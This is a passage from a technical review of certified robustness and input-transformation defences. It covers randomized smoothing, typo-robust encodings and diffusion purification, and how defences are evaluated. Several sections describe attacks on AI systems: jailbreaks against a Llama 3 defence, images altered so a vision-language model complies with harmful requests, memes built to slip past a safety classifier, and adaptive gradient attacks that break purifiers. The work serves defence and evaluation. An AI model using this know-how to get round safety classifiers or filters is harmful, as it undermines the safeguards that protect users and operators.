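| Balanced encoding and BERT | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The figures for the first three systems are only upper limits. Nobody could check every typo for these systems, so the figures come from a restricted search for damaging typos, and a more thorough search might lower the figures.

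The balanced encoding gains 3.4 points of ordinary accuracy over the most stable one. The worst typos reduce its accuracy more, but it is still 1.3 points more accurate under them. In tests on movie reviews, raising γ kept improving ordinary accuracy, while accuracy under the worst typos rose at first and then fell.

The encoding lowers ordinary accuracy by 10.1 points compared with plain BERT. If some inputs contain the worst possible typos and the rest contain none, the encoding is more accurate overall than plain BERT once about 14% of inputs are under attack, and more accurate than the typo corrector once about 6% are. Both thresholds could be lower, since the other systems' accuracy under attack may be below the upper limits used here.

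The loss of accuracy also depends on the task and the kind of typo. The balanced encoding lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.9 points on a test of recognising paraphrases, but by 15.5 points on a large test of logical inference. Scrambling the middle letters of words is much easier to guard against. It doesn't change the first letter, the last letter or the sorted middle letters, so only pairs like "form" and "from" have to share a code. With this encoding, average accuracy was 81.4% both with and without scrambling, while plain BERT fell from 86.2% to 15.7% under attack.

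Current language models probably handle typos much better than BERT. But nobody can run them on 10⁹⁷ versions of a review, so a guarantee would still require an encoding or some other method.

### Voting on random fragments

Merging can't help if an attacker may replace a word with any other word, since all words would then need the same code. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, developed a defense against this kind of attack on images. The system queries the model many times, each time showing it only a few randomly chosen pixels, and returns the most common answer.

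The same proof works for text. Suppose a text has n tokens, each vote uses k of them, and an attacker can replace up to r.

1. Let p be the share of all possible selections of k tokens for which the model gives the winning answer.
2. If a selection contains no replaced token, the model receives the same fragment before and after the attack, so its answer stays the same.
3. The share of selections that contain no replaced token is C(n − r, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.
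4. The attack can affect only the other selections, so p can fall by at most Δ = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).
5. If p − Δ is more than one half, the winning answer keeps its majority and the output cannot change.

If an input has 100 tokens, 5 of them are replaced, and each selection shows 10, a selection avoids every replaced token with probability 0.584. Δ is then 0.416, so the original vote needs more than 91.6% agreement. The next table compares this with showing fewer or more tokens. Its last column gives the largest number of replacements that a unanimous vote could withstand.

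| Tokens shown out of 100 | Chance of avoiding all 5 replaced tokens | Agreement needed | Limit with a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.770 | 73.0% | 12 replacements |
| 10 | 0.584 | 91.6% | 6 replacements |
| 20 | 0.319 | Impossible | 3 replacements |

Showing fewer tokens lowers the agreement needed but also makes agreement harder to reach. For example, five random words from a complaint may not reveal what the customer is complaining about.

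There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 tokens from 100, so in practice p has to be estimated from a sample. Ten unanimous votes give 95% confidence only that p is above 74%, which is just enough to withstand five replacements when 5 tokens are shown. When 10 are shown, withstanding five replacements takes 35 unanimous votes. Because p is estimated, such a certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which more votes can reduce.

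Levine and Feizi used 1,000 votes to identify the leading answer and another 10,000 to estimate its share. The table shows some of their results on handwritten digits. The last column gives the number of changed pixels that the median image's certificate covers.

| Pixels shown out of 784 | Accuracy | Changed pixels covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | None |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
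| 100 | 98.8% | 4 |

Showing the model more pixels, up to about 45, improved both accuracy and the guarantee because the votes became more consistent. Beyond that, accuracy kept rising but the guarantee weakened, since more of the fragments would include a changed pixel. On ordinary photographs, the guarantee covered a median of 16 changed pixels when the method showed 1,000 of about 50,000 pixels. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 76% for an unprotected network.

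The classifier had been trained on fragments, with hidden pixels marked by a code that no real colour uses. Painting them grey instead worked almost as well. A competing method gave them random colours, and its median certificate covered only four pixels on digits and one on photographs. Levine and Feizi explain that with random colours, the classifier can't distinguish the real pixels from the hidden ones. Someone who redacts part of an input should therefore mark the missing part in a way the model can detect.

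Attacks on the digit classifier had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, although the certificate covered only 8. The proof allows for a model that changes its answer on every fragment with an altered pixel, which real models rarely do.

### Adding noise to the whole input

Some attacks change every pixel very slightly, so no fragment would be free of them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter dealt with these in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their method adds random Gaussian noise to the whole image, classifies many noisy copies and takes a vote. With two classes, the answer can't change if the attacker moves the image by less than

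R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of the winning class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius R is about 0.64.

The formula works because a small shift barely changes a wide cloud of noisy copies. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give the lowest share that the winning class could have after a shift of size δ:

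Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

With the same numbers, a shift of 0.3 could lower the share from 90% to 75%, and a shift of 0.64 could lower it to 50%, which is no longer a majority.

More noise increases the radius only if the model can still recognise the image. In this example, doubling σ to 1 would increase the radius if p stayed above about 74%. Below that, the radius would shrink because the noise would hide too much of the image.

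The radius is a distance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. If they run from 0 to 1 and an attacker spreads the change evenly, a radius of 0.64 allows each value to change by about 0.0016, less than half of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Brightening the whole image by 0.01 would move it a distance of about 3.9, well outside the certified radius.

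### Certificates for text classifiers

Long texts can usually lose a larger share of their words than short ones and still be understandable. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore make the deletion rate depend on length. In their basic version, each token disappears with probability

max(p_min, 1 − k / length)

If k is 50 and the minimum rate p_min is low, a 100-token text loses half its tokens and a 500-token text loses 90%, so about 50 remain in each. The certificate covers insertions and deletions as well as replacements. This needs a more complicated proof than the one above, because the altered text may have a different length and therefore a different deletion rate.

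Huang and colleagues tested the method with RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, on reviews, spam and unreliable news. Compared with earlier methods that used a fixed rate, the average number of edits covered rose by more than 50%, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most two points. They also report that the median number of altered texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10 million ways to replace one token in a text of 200, so an increase of 30 orders of magnitude amounts to only about five more edits.

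*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies answers from GPT-3.5 without access to its internals. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The system then replaces random words with synonyms, keeps the largest group of variants with similar meanings and takes a vote over them. The reported certificates cover an average of 1.58 changed words for movie reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for maths problems. A method that only masks words covered 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. Taking the synonyms from a dictionary made the process about 6.8 times faster than having a language model fill the gaps.

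These certificates are better read as estimates of robustness than as guarantees. They apply to the shortened text, but an attacker who edits the original might change which words the language model keeps. The proof also assumes that an altered word has no influence once it is masked, but the system fills the gap with a synonym of that word. If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", the replacement might be "courteous", so the attack still affects the vote. Finally, the method estimates one term in the bound by assuming that two events are independent, which an attacker could make false.

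### A certificate that doesn't follow from its proof

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses random fragments to defend against jailbreaks. The system hides random tokens in the user's message but always keeps the fixed instructions around it. A version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on such fragments then responds to each one, and a vote over its responses determines whether the system refuses.

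With 70% of the user's tokens shown, the success rate of one strong attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 96.5% to 94.1%. Cheng and colleagues also report that the certificates cover an average of 14.6 altered tokens for this attack.

The theorem states the wrong condition. It requires the winning answer's lead over the other answer to exceed 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the chance that a fragment contains no altered token, but the proof leads to 2(1 − ρ). If the model receives 70% of the tokens, any one altered token appears in 70% of the fragments, so ρ is 0.3. The theorem then requires a lead of 0.4, while the proof requires 1.4, which is impossible because a lead cannot exceed 1. No proof that works for every model can cover even one alteration at this rate, because a model might change its answer whenever it receives the altered token, and its original answer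 would then lose the majority.

The drop in successful attacks is still evidence that the defence works against those attacks. But a valid certificate would require showing less than half of the message. With 10% shown, it could cover at most six altered tokens, and accuracy would probably be much lower. In the study, accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 68.3% with 90% of the tokens shown to 34.2% with 10% shown, when guessing would get about 25%.

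Anyone who relies on a certificate can do a similar check. They can assume that the model changes its answer whenever it receives an altered part, then use the share of the input that each vote uses to work out whether the majority answer would stay the same.

### Certificates for models that handle images and text

Voting requires a limited number of possible answers, but a language model can phrase a refusal in countless ways. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) solve this by having a second model sort the replies. They tested attacks in which a harmful request comes with an image altered to make the model comply. The system makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise to each, and leaves the request unchanged. LLaVA 1.6 answers each version, and Gemma 2 9B judges each answer harmful or harmless. If most are harmless, the radius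 formula gives how far an attacker could alter the image without changing that majority. The same method could work for a robot that chooses from a fixed list of commands.

The guarantee depends on what kinds of mistake the judge makes. Seferis and colleagues prove that the radius remains valid if the judge is wrong less than half the time, but they assume that it makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose it approves every harmless answer and 10% of harmful ones. If only 45% of the answers are harmless, the judge will approve 50.5%, and the system could certify that most answers are harmless when most are harmful. A majority is also a low standard for safety, since up to half the replies to noisy images may be harmful. To benefit from the vote, a service would have to withhold those replies.

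The certificate covers changes to the image but not to the text. Adding a separate certificate for the text wouldn't solve this, because each certificate holds only if the other input stays the same. Delattre and colleagues therefore derive a joint certificate. They tested it with LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier, on memes whose picture and caption are harmless alone but hateful together. The attacker may alter the picture slightly and add tokens to the end of the text.

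On 100 examples for which at least one method gave a useful certificate, the joint method covered an average image shift of 3.76 with one added token, while an image-only certificate covered 3.99. The joint method covered an average of 3.07 added tokens, compared with 3.26 for a text-only certificate. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the guarantee covered an average of only 0.33 tokens. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe.

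These image radii aren't comparable with those from a majority vote. The system calls an input unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy versions look unsafe to the classifier, or about one in 22,000. For a threshold τ, the radius is

R = σ (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, lowering the threshold from one half to 0.0046% raises the radius from 0.64 to about 2.6. The low threshold makes it hard for an attacker to hide unsafe content but could also cause many false alarms. A harmless meme would count as unsafe if the classifier flagged one in 20,000 of its noisy versions.

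### What a certificate costs to compute

An ordinary answer takes one run of the model, while a certificate takes hundreds or thousands:

| Certificate | Model | Random versions per input |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 1,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | RoBERTa | 5,000 |
| Seferis and colleagues | LLaVA 1.6 | up to 10,000 |
| Delattre and colleagues | LLaVA-Guard | 10,000 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 100,000 |

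This took Delattre and colleagues about 500 seconds per input on one H100, a powerful data-centre chip. A faster version took 44 seconds but reduced the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55.

Seferis and colleagues show that far fewer samples can be enough. On four A100s, an older chip, 1,000 samples took about 38 seconds, while 100 took 2.8 seconds and still gave about 60% of the radius. The time was almost constant at 1.6 seconds for up to about 50 samples, because the chips could process them all at once. That is acceptable for checking a suspicious upload, but it would take a lot of computing time to do for every message in a busy chat service.

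Certifying only a sample of inputs before deployment takes less computation. It shows which of two designs is more stable on average, but gives no guarantee for inputs that arrive later. With robust encodings, many sentences take little computation to certify because they have only one encoded form and need a single run.

### New situations and stable mistakes

A certificate covers a specified set of alterations to one particular input, and that set usually leaves out the changes that distribution shift brings. Fog, a different camera or a new dialect alters more than a few pixels or words. Even the slight increase in brightness described earlier was outside the radius for Gaussian noise. A new certificate computed for a foggy image would show only that similar foggy images get the same answer.

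A certified answer may still be wrong. A system that labels every image "road clear" can be certified against every possible alteration, including one that adds a mattress to the road. Researchers therefore usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a system both gets right and can certify. But measuring this requires labelled test data, and if those data resemble the training data, the figure may not hold in a new setting.

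Voting on fragments could even favour a shortcut. A detector that relies on the game engine's roadside texture, which fails as a cue on real roads, would find it in almost any part of a picture, so most fragments would lead to the same answer and the certificate would be large. A more reliable cue, such as the shape of the kerb, might be visible only when enough of the picture remains, so a detector that relies on it could have a smaller certificate.

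Sometimes a certificate proves that a system makes mistakes. "The film was good" and "The film was not good" differ by one inserted word. If a certificate for the first sentence covers any single insertion, the system must give both sentences the same label, and one of those labels is wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning. A larger certificate is an improvement only if the correct answer is the same for every input it covers.

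## Testing the transformation, including against someone who knows about it

A certified answer can still be wrong, so developers also have to test the transformation on inputs with known answers. A sensible order is:

1. Collect familiar inputs, inputs from the new setting, and rare inputs in which the removed detail matters.
2. Run four versions of the system on all of them.
3. Ask experts to do the task from the degraded inputs alone.
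4. Train a probe to recover whatever the transformation should have removed.
5. If anyone has a reason to manipulate the inputs, attack the whole system, including the transformation.

Developers usually have to search for the rare inputs. If one case in 50 depends on the removed detail, a random sample of 500 contains only about ten.

### Four versions of one system

Suppose a model detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Each hospital prints its own label in a top corner of the image, and some hospitals treat far more collapsed lungs than others. The developers suspect that the model uses the label as a shortcut, so they plan to crop the edges. But the crop can cut off the very top of the lung, which may be the only place a small collapse is visible.

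They compare the original model on whole images, the same frozen model on cropped images, a model retrained on cropped copies of the original training images, and a model trained on whole images from more hospitals. None of the versions has trained on images from the new hospital. Half of the rare cases are healthy lungs, so guessing would get 50% of them right. All the figures in this table are invented:

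| Version | Familiar hospitals (2,000 images) | New hospital (2,000 images) | Rare cases (200 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, original model | 92% | 74% | 85% |
| Cropped image, original model | 88% | 80% | 58% |
| Cropped image, retrained model | 91% | 86% | 61% |
| Whole image, broader training | 92% | 87% | 84% |
| Radiologists, whole image | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| Radiologists, cropped image | 95% | 95% | 63% |

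Cropping raises the original model's score by six points at the new hospital, but lowers it by four points at familiar hospitals and by 27 on the rare cases. Retraining on crops adds another six points at the new hospital. Both models see the same cropped images, so the original model must have made many of its mistakes because it had never trained on crops.

Broader training does about as well at the new hospital, where the one-point difference is within sampling error, and scores 23 points higher on the rare cases. Developers who can get images from more hospitals should therefore leave the images intact.

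If they can't retrain at all, the choice depends on the mix of cases. Suppose 2% of cases are rare ones and a share s comes from the new hospital. Cropping breaks even when

4(0.98 − s) + 27 × 0.02 = 6s

which gives s = 0.45. If a mistake on a rare case is ten times as bad as any other mistake, the break-even share rises to 93%.

Using the same images for every version also lets the developers count how many answers changed in each direction. The gain of six points at the new hospital could mean that cropping corrected 180 answers and made 60 correct ones wrong. Those 60 images are worth looking at one by one, since they may share a problem the developers can fix.

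### What experts and probes can show

In the invented results, radiologists do almost as well with cropped images as with whole ones on ordinary cases, so the crop keeps nearly everything they need. On the rare cases, their score falls from 94% to 63%, about the same as the retrained model's. More training on crops would probably not help with those cases, because cropping removes the evidence.

If experts do well with the degraded input but the model does badly, the model needs better training. A test in which the experts also do badly is harder to interpret. Nobody could fly a drone from a list of 40 moving points, but the network that Kaufmann and colleagues trained could. Unless people can read the degraded input, poor results from experts don't show that the degradation removed information the task requires.

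The experts shouldn't see the originals first, and they need the option of answering "can't tell". Their confidence is a poor measure of what the rewrite left out. A pharmacist who read only the rewritten question about the feverish child, for example, would confidently name a standard dose. The test therefore has to compare each expert's answer with the correct answer to the original question.

A probe tests whether the transformation left in something it should have removed. In this case, it would be a new classifier that predicts the hospital from the cropped image. Suppose it is right 99% of the time with whole images from two hospitals in equal numbers, and 72% of the time with crops. The printed label is gone, but something else, perhaps the contrast, still reveals the hospital. All the images of one patient should go into either the probe's training set or its test set, or the probe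 may recognise patients instead of hospitals.

As with gradient reversal, the cue may remain even if a probe scores only 50%. If a probe does find the cue, the diagnostic model still may not use it. The developers could check whether it does by giving one hospital's images the contrast of the other's and counting how many diagnoses change.

### Transformations that hid useful gradients

An attacker can search for the inputs on which a system fails, so good average accuracy is little evidence of security. Many attacks on image classifiers use the *gradient*, which shows how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error and repeats this many times. Researchers often limit the total change to each pixel to 8/255, or eight levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

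A transformation can make the gradient useless without making the classifier any more robust. Suppose a system rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 32. Raising a pixel from 100 to 101 changes nothing, because both values round to 96. The gradient is therefore zero and doesn't show an attacker how to change the pixel. But raising a pixel from 110 to 113 changes the rounded value from 96 to 128, so an attacker can still find the weakness by another method.

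Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that researchers had presented at a leading conference that year. Seven depended on this effect. The three researchers got past six of them completely and one partly. When a transformation had no useful gradient, they used the gradient of a smoother function that behaved similarly. When it was random, they averaged over many random draws. These are some of the results, from tests with different datasets and limits on the change:

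| Defence | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy after allowing for hidden gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five transformations, including cropping and JPEG compression | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which projects images onto likely ones | 46% | 9% |
| Coarse brightness code, with training on attacked images | 80% | 30% |

A model trained on attacked images without the coarse brightness code kept 47% accuracy under attack, so adding the code made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training against an attack that was too weak. PixelDefend did not improve the robustness of a model trained on attacked images.

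Another defence, Defense-GAN, replaced each picture of a digit with the closest one that an image generator could produce. Athalye and colleagues found pictures that the generator could produce exactly and that the classifier still got wrong. A perfect projection would leave such a picture unchanged. Making an input familiar therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer, even when the projection works as intended. (In practice their attack on this defence succeeded only 45% of the time, because the projection was imperfect.)

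They list several signs that a test has been misled by hidden gradients:

- Attacks that take one step do better than attacks that take many.
- Attackers without access to the model do better than attackers with full access.
- Random search finds mistakes that the gradient-based attack misses.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make attacks more successful.
- Attacks sometimes fail even with no limit on the change.

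The last sign is conclusive because an attacker with no limit could replace the whole image. A defence may show none of these signs and still have hidden gradients.

A fair test is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. If the developers change the defence, they need a new attack. They should also combine the results of different attacks image by image. If one attack fools the system on 30 images out of 100 and another fools it on a different 30, accuracy is 70% against each attack alone, but the system withstands both on only 40% of the images.

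### Diffusion purification and its revised figures

Diffusion models later seemed to succeed where PixelDefend had failed. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) designed DiffPure to remove deliberate attacks. This is the same noising and denoising method that did badly on fog. They prove that adding noise brings the distributions of attacked and clean images closer together, but more noise also steadily lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

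The reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.0% on ordinary images and 70.6% under attacks with changes of up to 8/255. The best comparable model trained on attacked images, without extra data, reached 65.2% under attack.

Calculating the gradient through all of DiffPure's denoising steps takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues therefore calculated it by solving a second equation, which takes little memory but depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead used a shorter denoising process so that they could calculate its gradient directly. DiffPure's accuracy under attack was then 46.8%, compared with 74.4% under the same kind of attack using the original gradient calculation.

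*ADBM* (2024) reports a second re-evaluation of DiffPure, which used the full gradient and averaged over many random draws. Accuracy was 90.5% on ordinary images and 45.8% under attack. DiffPure still protects a classifier, since such attacks reduce an ordinary classifier's accuracy to about zero. But although it originally beat models trained on attacked images, in this re-evaluation it did worse than all of those in the original comparison.

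The size of the revision depends on the kind of attack. When the limit applied to the combined size of all the changes instead of the largest one, Lee and Kim measured 79.5%, only about two points lower than with the standard set of attacks. DiffPure also isn't designed for one kind of attack, whereas a model trained against one kind can be almost defenceless against another.

Lee and Kim also tested other defences. In this table, the first attack treats the transformation as if it left the image unchanged, one of the shortcuts that had worked against defences in 2018:

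| Defence | Accuracy, transformation ignored in the gradient | Accuracy, gradient through the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0% |

An attack that exposed the weaknesses of one generation of defences was thus much too weak to test the next. *FlowPure* (2025) describes a newer attack that works better against diffusion purifiers than earlier ones, so even the revised figures are upper limits on robustness.

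### Randomness, compression or a return to familiar images

DiffPure uses fresh random noise every time, so an attacker can't know exactly how it will transform an image. To test how much this matters, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, gave the attacker the random draws. They compared a version that uses randomness only when adding noise with one that also uses it when removing noise. Knowing the draws for adding noise was enough to defeat the first version almost completely, but the second kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the draws for removing noise. They conclude that the protection comes mainly from randomness and that diffusion models' ability to clean images can be weak.

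In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) found that robustness rose steadily as they increased the share of fresh noise in each denoising step. This result fits the same explanation, but it can't show whether the system became harder to fool or only harder to test.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, separated the two effects. Against a version of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, an ordinary attack left 71.9% accuracy. An attack that averaged over random draws lowered this to 59.3%, and one that knew the draws in advance lowered it to 23.7%. Attackers normally don't know the draws, so the last test is stricter than most systems will face. But randomness protects less when an attacker can retry. If a manipulated image succeeds 30% of the time, someone who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance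 of succeeding at least once.

The remaining 23.7% needs another explanation. Liu and Wei found that purification moved the attacked images further from the clean ones, from a distance of about 1.1 to 3.6, so it wasn't restoring the clean images. As a group, purified images did resemble clean images more than attacked ones did, so there was some return to familiar data. But across methods and noise levels, a closer resemblance didn't reliably go with more robustness.

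Compression explained the results much better. For fixed random draws, Liu and Wei define the compression rate of a purifier f as

CR = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

where η is a small change to the clean image x. At a rate of 0.25, the change is a quarter of its original size when it reaches the classifier. Adding more noise lowered the rate and raised the accuracy under attack:

| Noise steps | Compression rate | Accuracy under attack, draws fixed |
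|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.30 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.20 | 35.3% |

Liu and Wei roughly predicted the accuracy from the compression rate and the size of the change needed to fool the unprotected classifier. For 100 steps they predicted 26% to 28%, slightly more than the measured 23.7%. They calculated the rate from random changes, but an attacker can look for changes that shrink less. Their analysis suggests looking in the directions in which natural images vary, because purification largely preserves changes in those directions and strongly compresses changes that make an image unlike a natural one.

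This is the same kind of stability as in the encoding for typos, except that the different versions of an input end up close together instead of identical. Measuring compression takes no gradients, so developers could use it as a quick first check to compare several designs before running a full attack on the best one.

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) describes a purifier that adds much more noise and then keeps the result within a certain range of distances from the input. The paper reports 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet under changes of up to 4/255, about two points above the previous record, and says that purifying an image takes about one second. Relying on the accuracy figure alone would be unwise, because it was measured with AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks that Lee and Kim found too weak for earlier purifiers.

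### Why compression-based defences are hard to assess

Ordinary image compression also discards small details, and it is much faster than a diffusion model. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested several compression methods in front of ImageNet classifiers. With JPEG compression, accuracy fell to 0.02% under an attack that used 400 steps and pixel changes of up to 8/255.

A learned compression method called Hyperprior had 79% accuracy under the same attack because the attack got no useful information from Hyperprior's gradients. Räber and colleagues showed this by replacing the gradients with random numbers, which gave almost the same result. When they trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradients instead, accuracy fell to 0.02%.

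For another method, CRDR, they could adjust how realistic the decompressed image looked. Here the number of attack steps made a large difference. These are the accuracies with changes of up to 8/255:

| Attack steps | CRDR, less realistic | CRDR, more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 400 | 1.5% | 6.5% |

A test that stopped the attack at ten steps would have overestimated the realistic version's robustness almost fourfold. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes attacks harder. Part of the realistic version's advantage exists without any attack, since it is 16 percentage points more accurate on ordinary images. But under a 400-step attack with changes of up to 4/255, it keeps 31% of its ordinary accuracy, while the other version keeps 17%, so realism seems to add some protection.

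This may seem to conflict with the finding that resemblance to clean images didn't predict the robustness of diffusion purifiers. One possible explanation is that obvious compression artefacts take an image outside the classifier's training distribution, while making an already natural-looking image more natural helps little. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

In tests by Räber and colleagues, realistic compression also lowered the accuracy of all 11 leading robust classifiers they tried. Developers who already have a robust classifier should assume that a transformation will make it worse until a test shows otherwise.

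Testing a slow defence thoroughly takes a lot of computing time. Räber and colleagues report that an improved diffusion purifier by Lee and Kim took more than an hour to process 100 images on one graphics card, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR. An attack with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step runs the purifier 4,000 times per image, which would take 40 hours at 36 seconds per run. Researchers therefore use fewer steps, fewer images or a simplified purifier, which makes the results less certain. A defence isn't more secure because it takes longer to test, and an attacker may be willing to use more computing time than the developers did.

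Keeping the transformation secret may not help much either. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed manipulated images against one publicly available purifier and tried them on eight others, which used filtering, compression or diffusion. The images succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with changes of up to 4/255. All the systems used the same classifier behind the purifier, which gave the attacker an advantage that a real attacker might not have. Such transfers succeeded only 5.8% of the time between different classifiers trained on attacked images.

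Text defenses have had much less of this testing. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), no published adaptive attack has broken either of the two main diffusion-based text purifiers. Given what happened with images, their reported robustness should count for little until someone has seriously tried to break them.

### Signs to watch in operation

Even a transformation that passed every test can stop working when the inputs change. To notice this, operators need to keep the raw inputs, or at least a random sample of them.

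The simplest thing to record is how much the transformation changes each input, such as the share of pixels it crops, the number of words it deletes or the distance between the image before and after. An unusually large change may mean that the input has no close match in the training distribution and that the transformation has replaced it with something unrelated. With a random purifier, operators would have to average several runs to notice anything unusual about the input itself, because in Liu and Wei's measurements the random draws affected the output about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did.

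Operators can also run the model on both the raw and the degraded input and count how often the answers differ. Suppose they differed for 6% of X-rays during testing, and a hospital now takes 1,000 X-rays a day. About 60 disagreements a day would be normal, and more than 83 would be very unlikely by chance. A radiologist should check a sample of the disagreements to see which answer is right. The radiologist should also check a few cases where the answers agree, because both can be wrong in the same way.

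The third thing to watch is the discarded material. If the hospital buys a scanner that places patients slightly higher in the picture, the crop will begin to cut off more of the lung, though the cropped images may still look normal. The operators can detect this by training a small classifier to distinguish this month's discarded edges from those in the test period. If it succeeds, someone should look at the edges and find out what has changed. Once confirmed diagnoses are available, the operators can also check whether the discarded edges predict them better than before, and if so, whether the edges contain real evidence or only a new shortcut. The edges may include patients' names, so they need the same protection as the full images.

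Before deployment, the operators should decide what to do when one of these measures crosses its limit. For the X-rays, they could send the whole images to a radiologist until the developers have repeated the tests on recent cases. Going back to the original model without the crop would be a poor fallback, since its poor accuracy at the new hospital was the reason for cropping.
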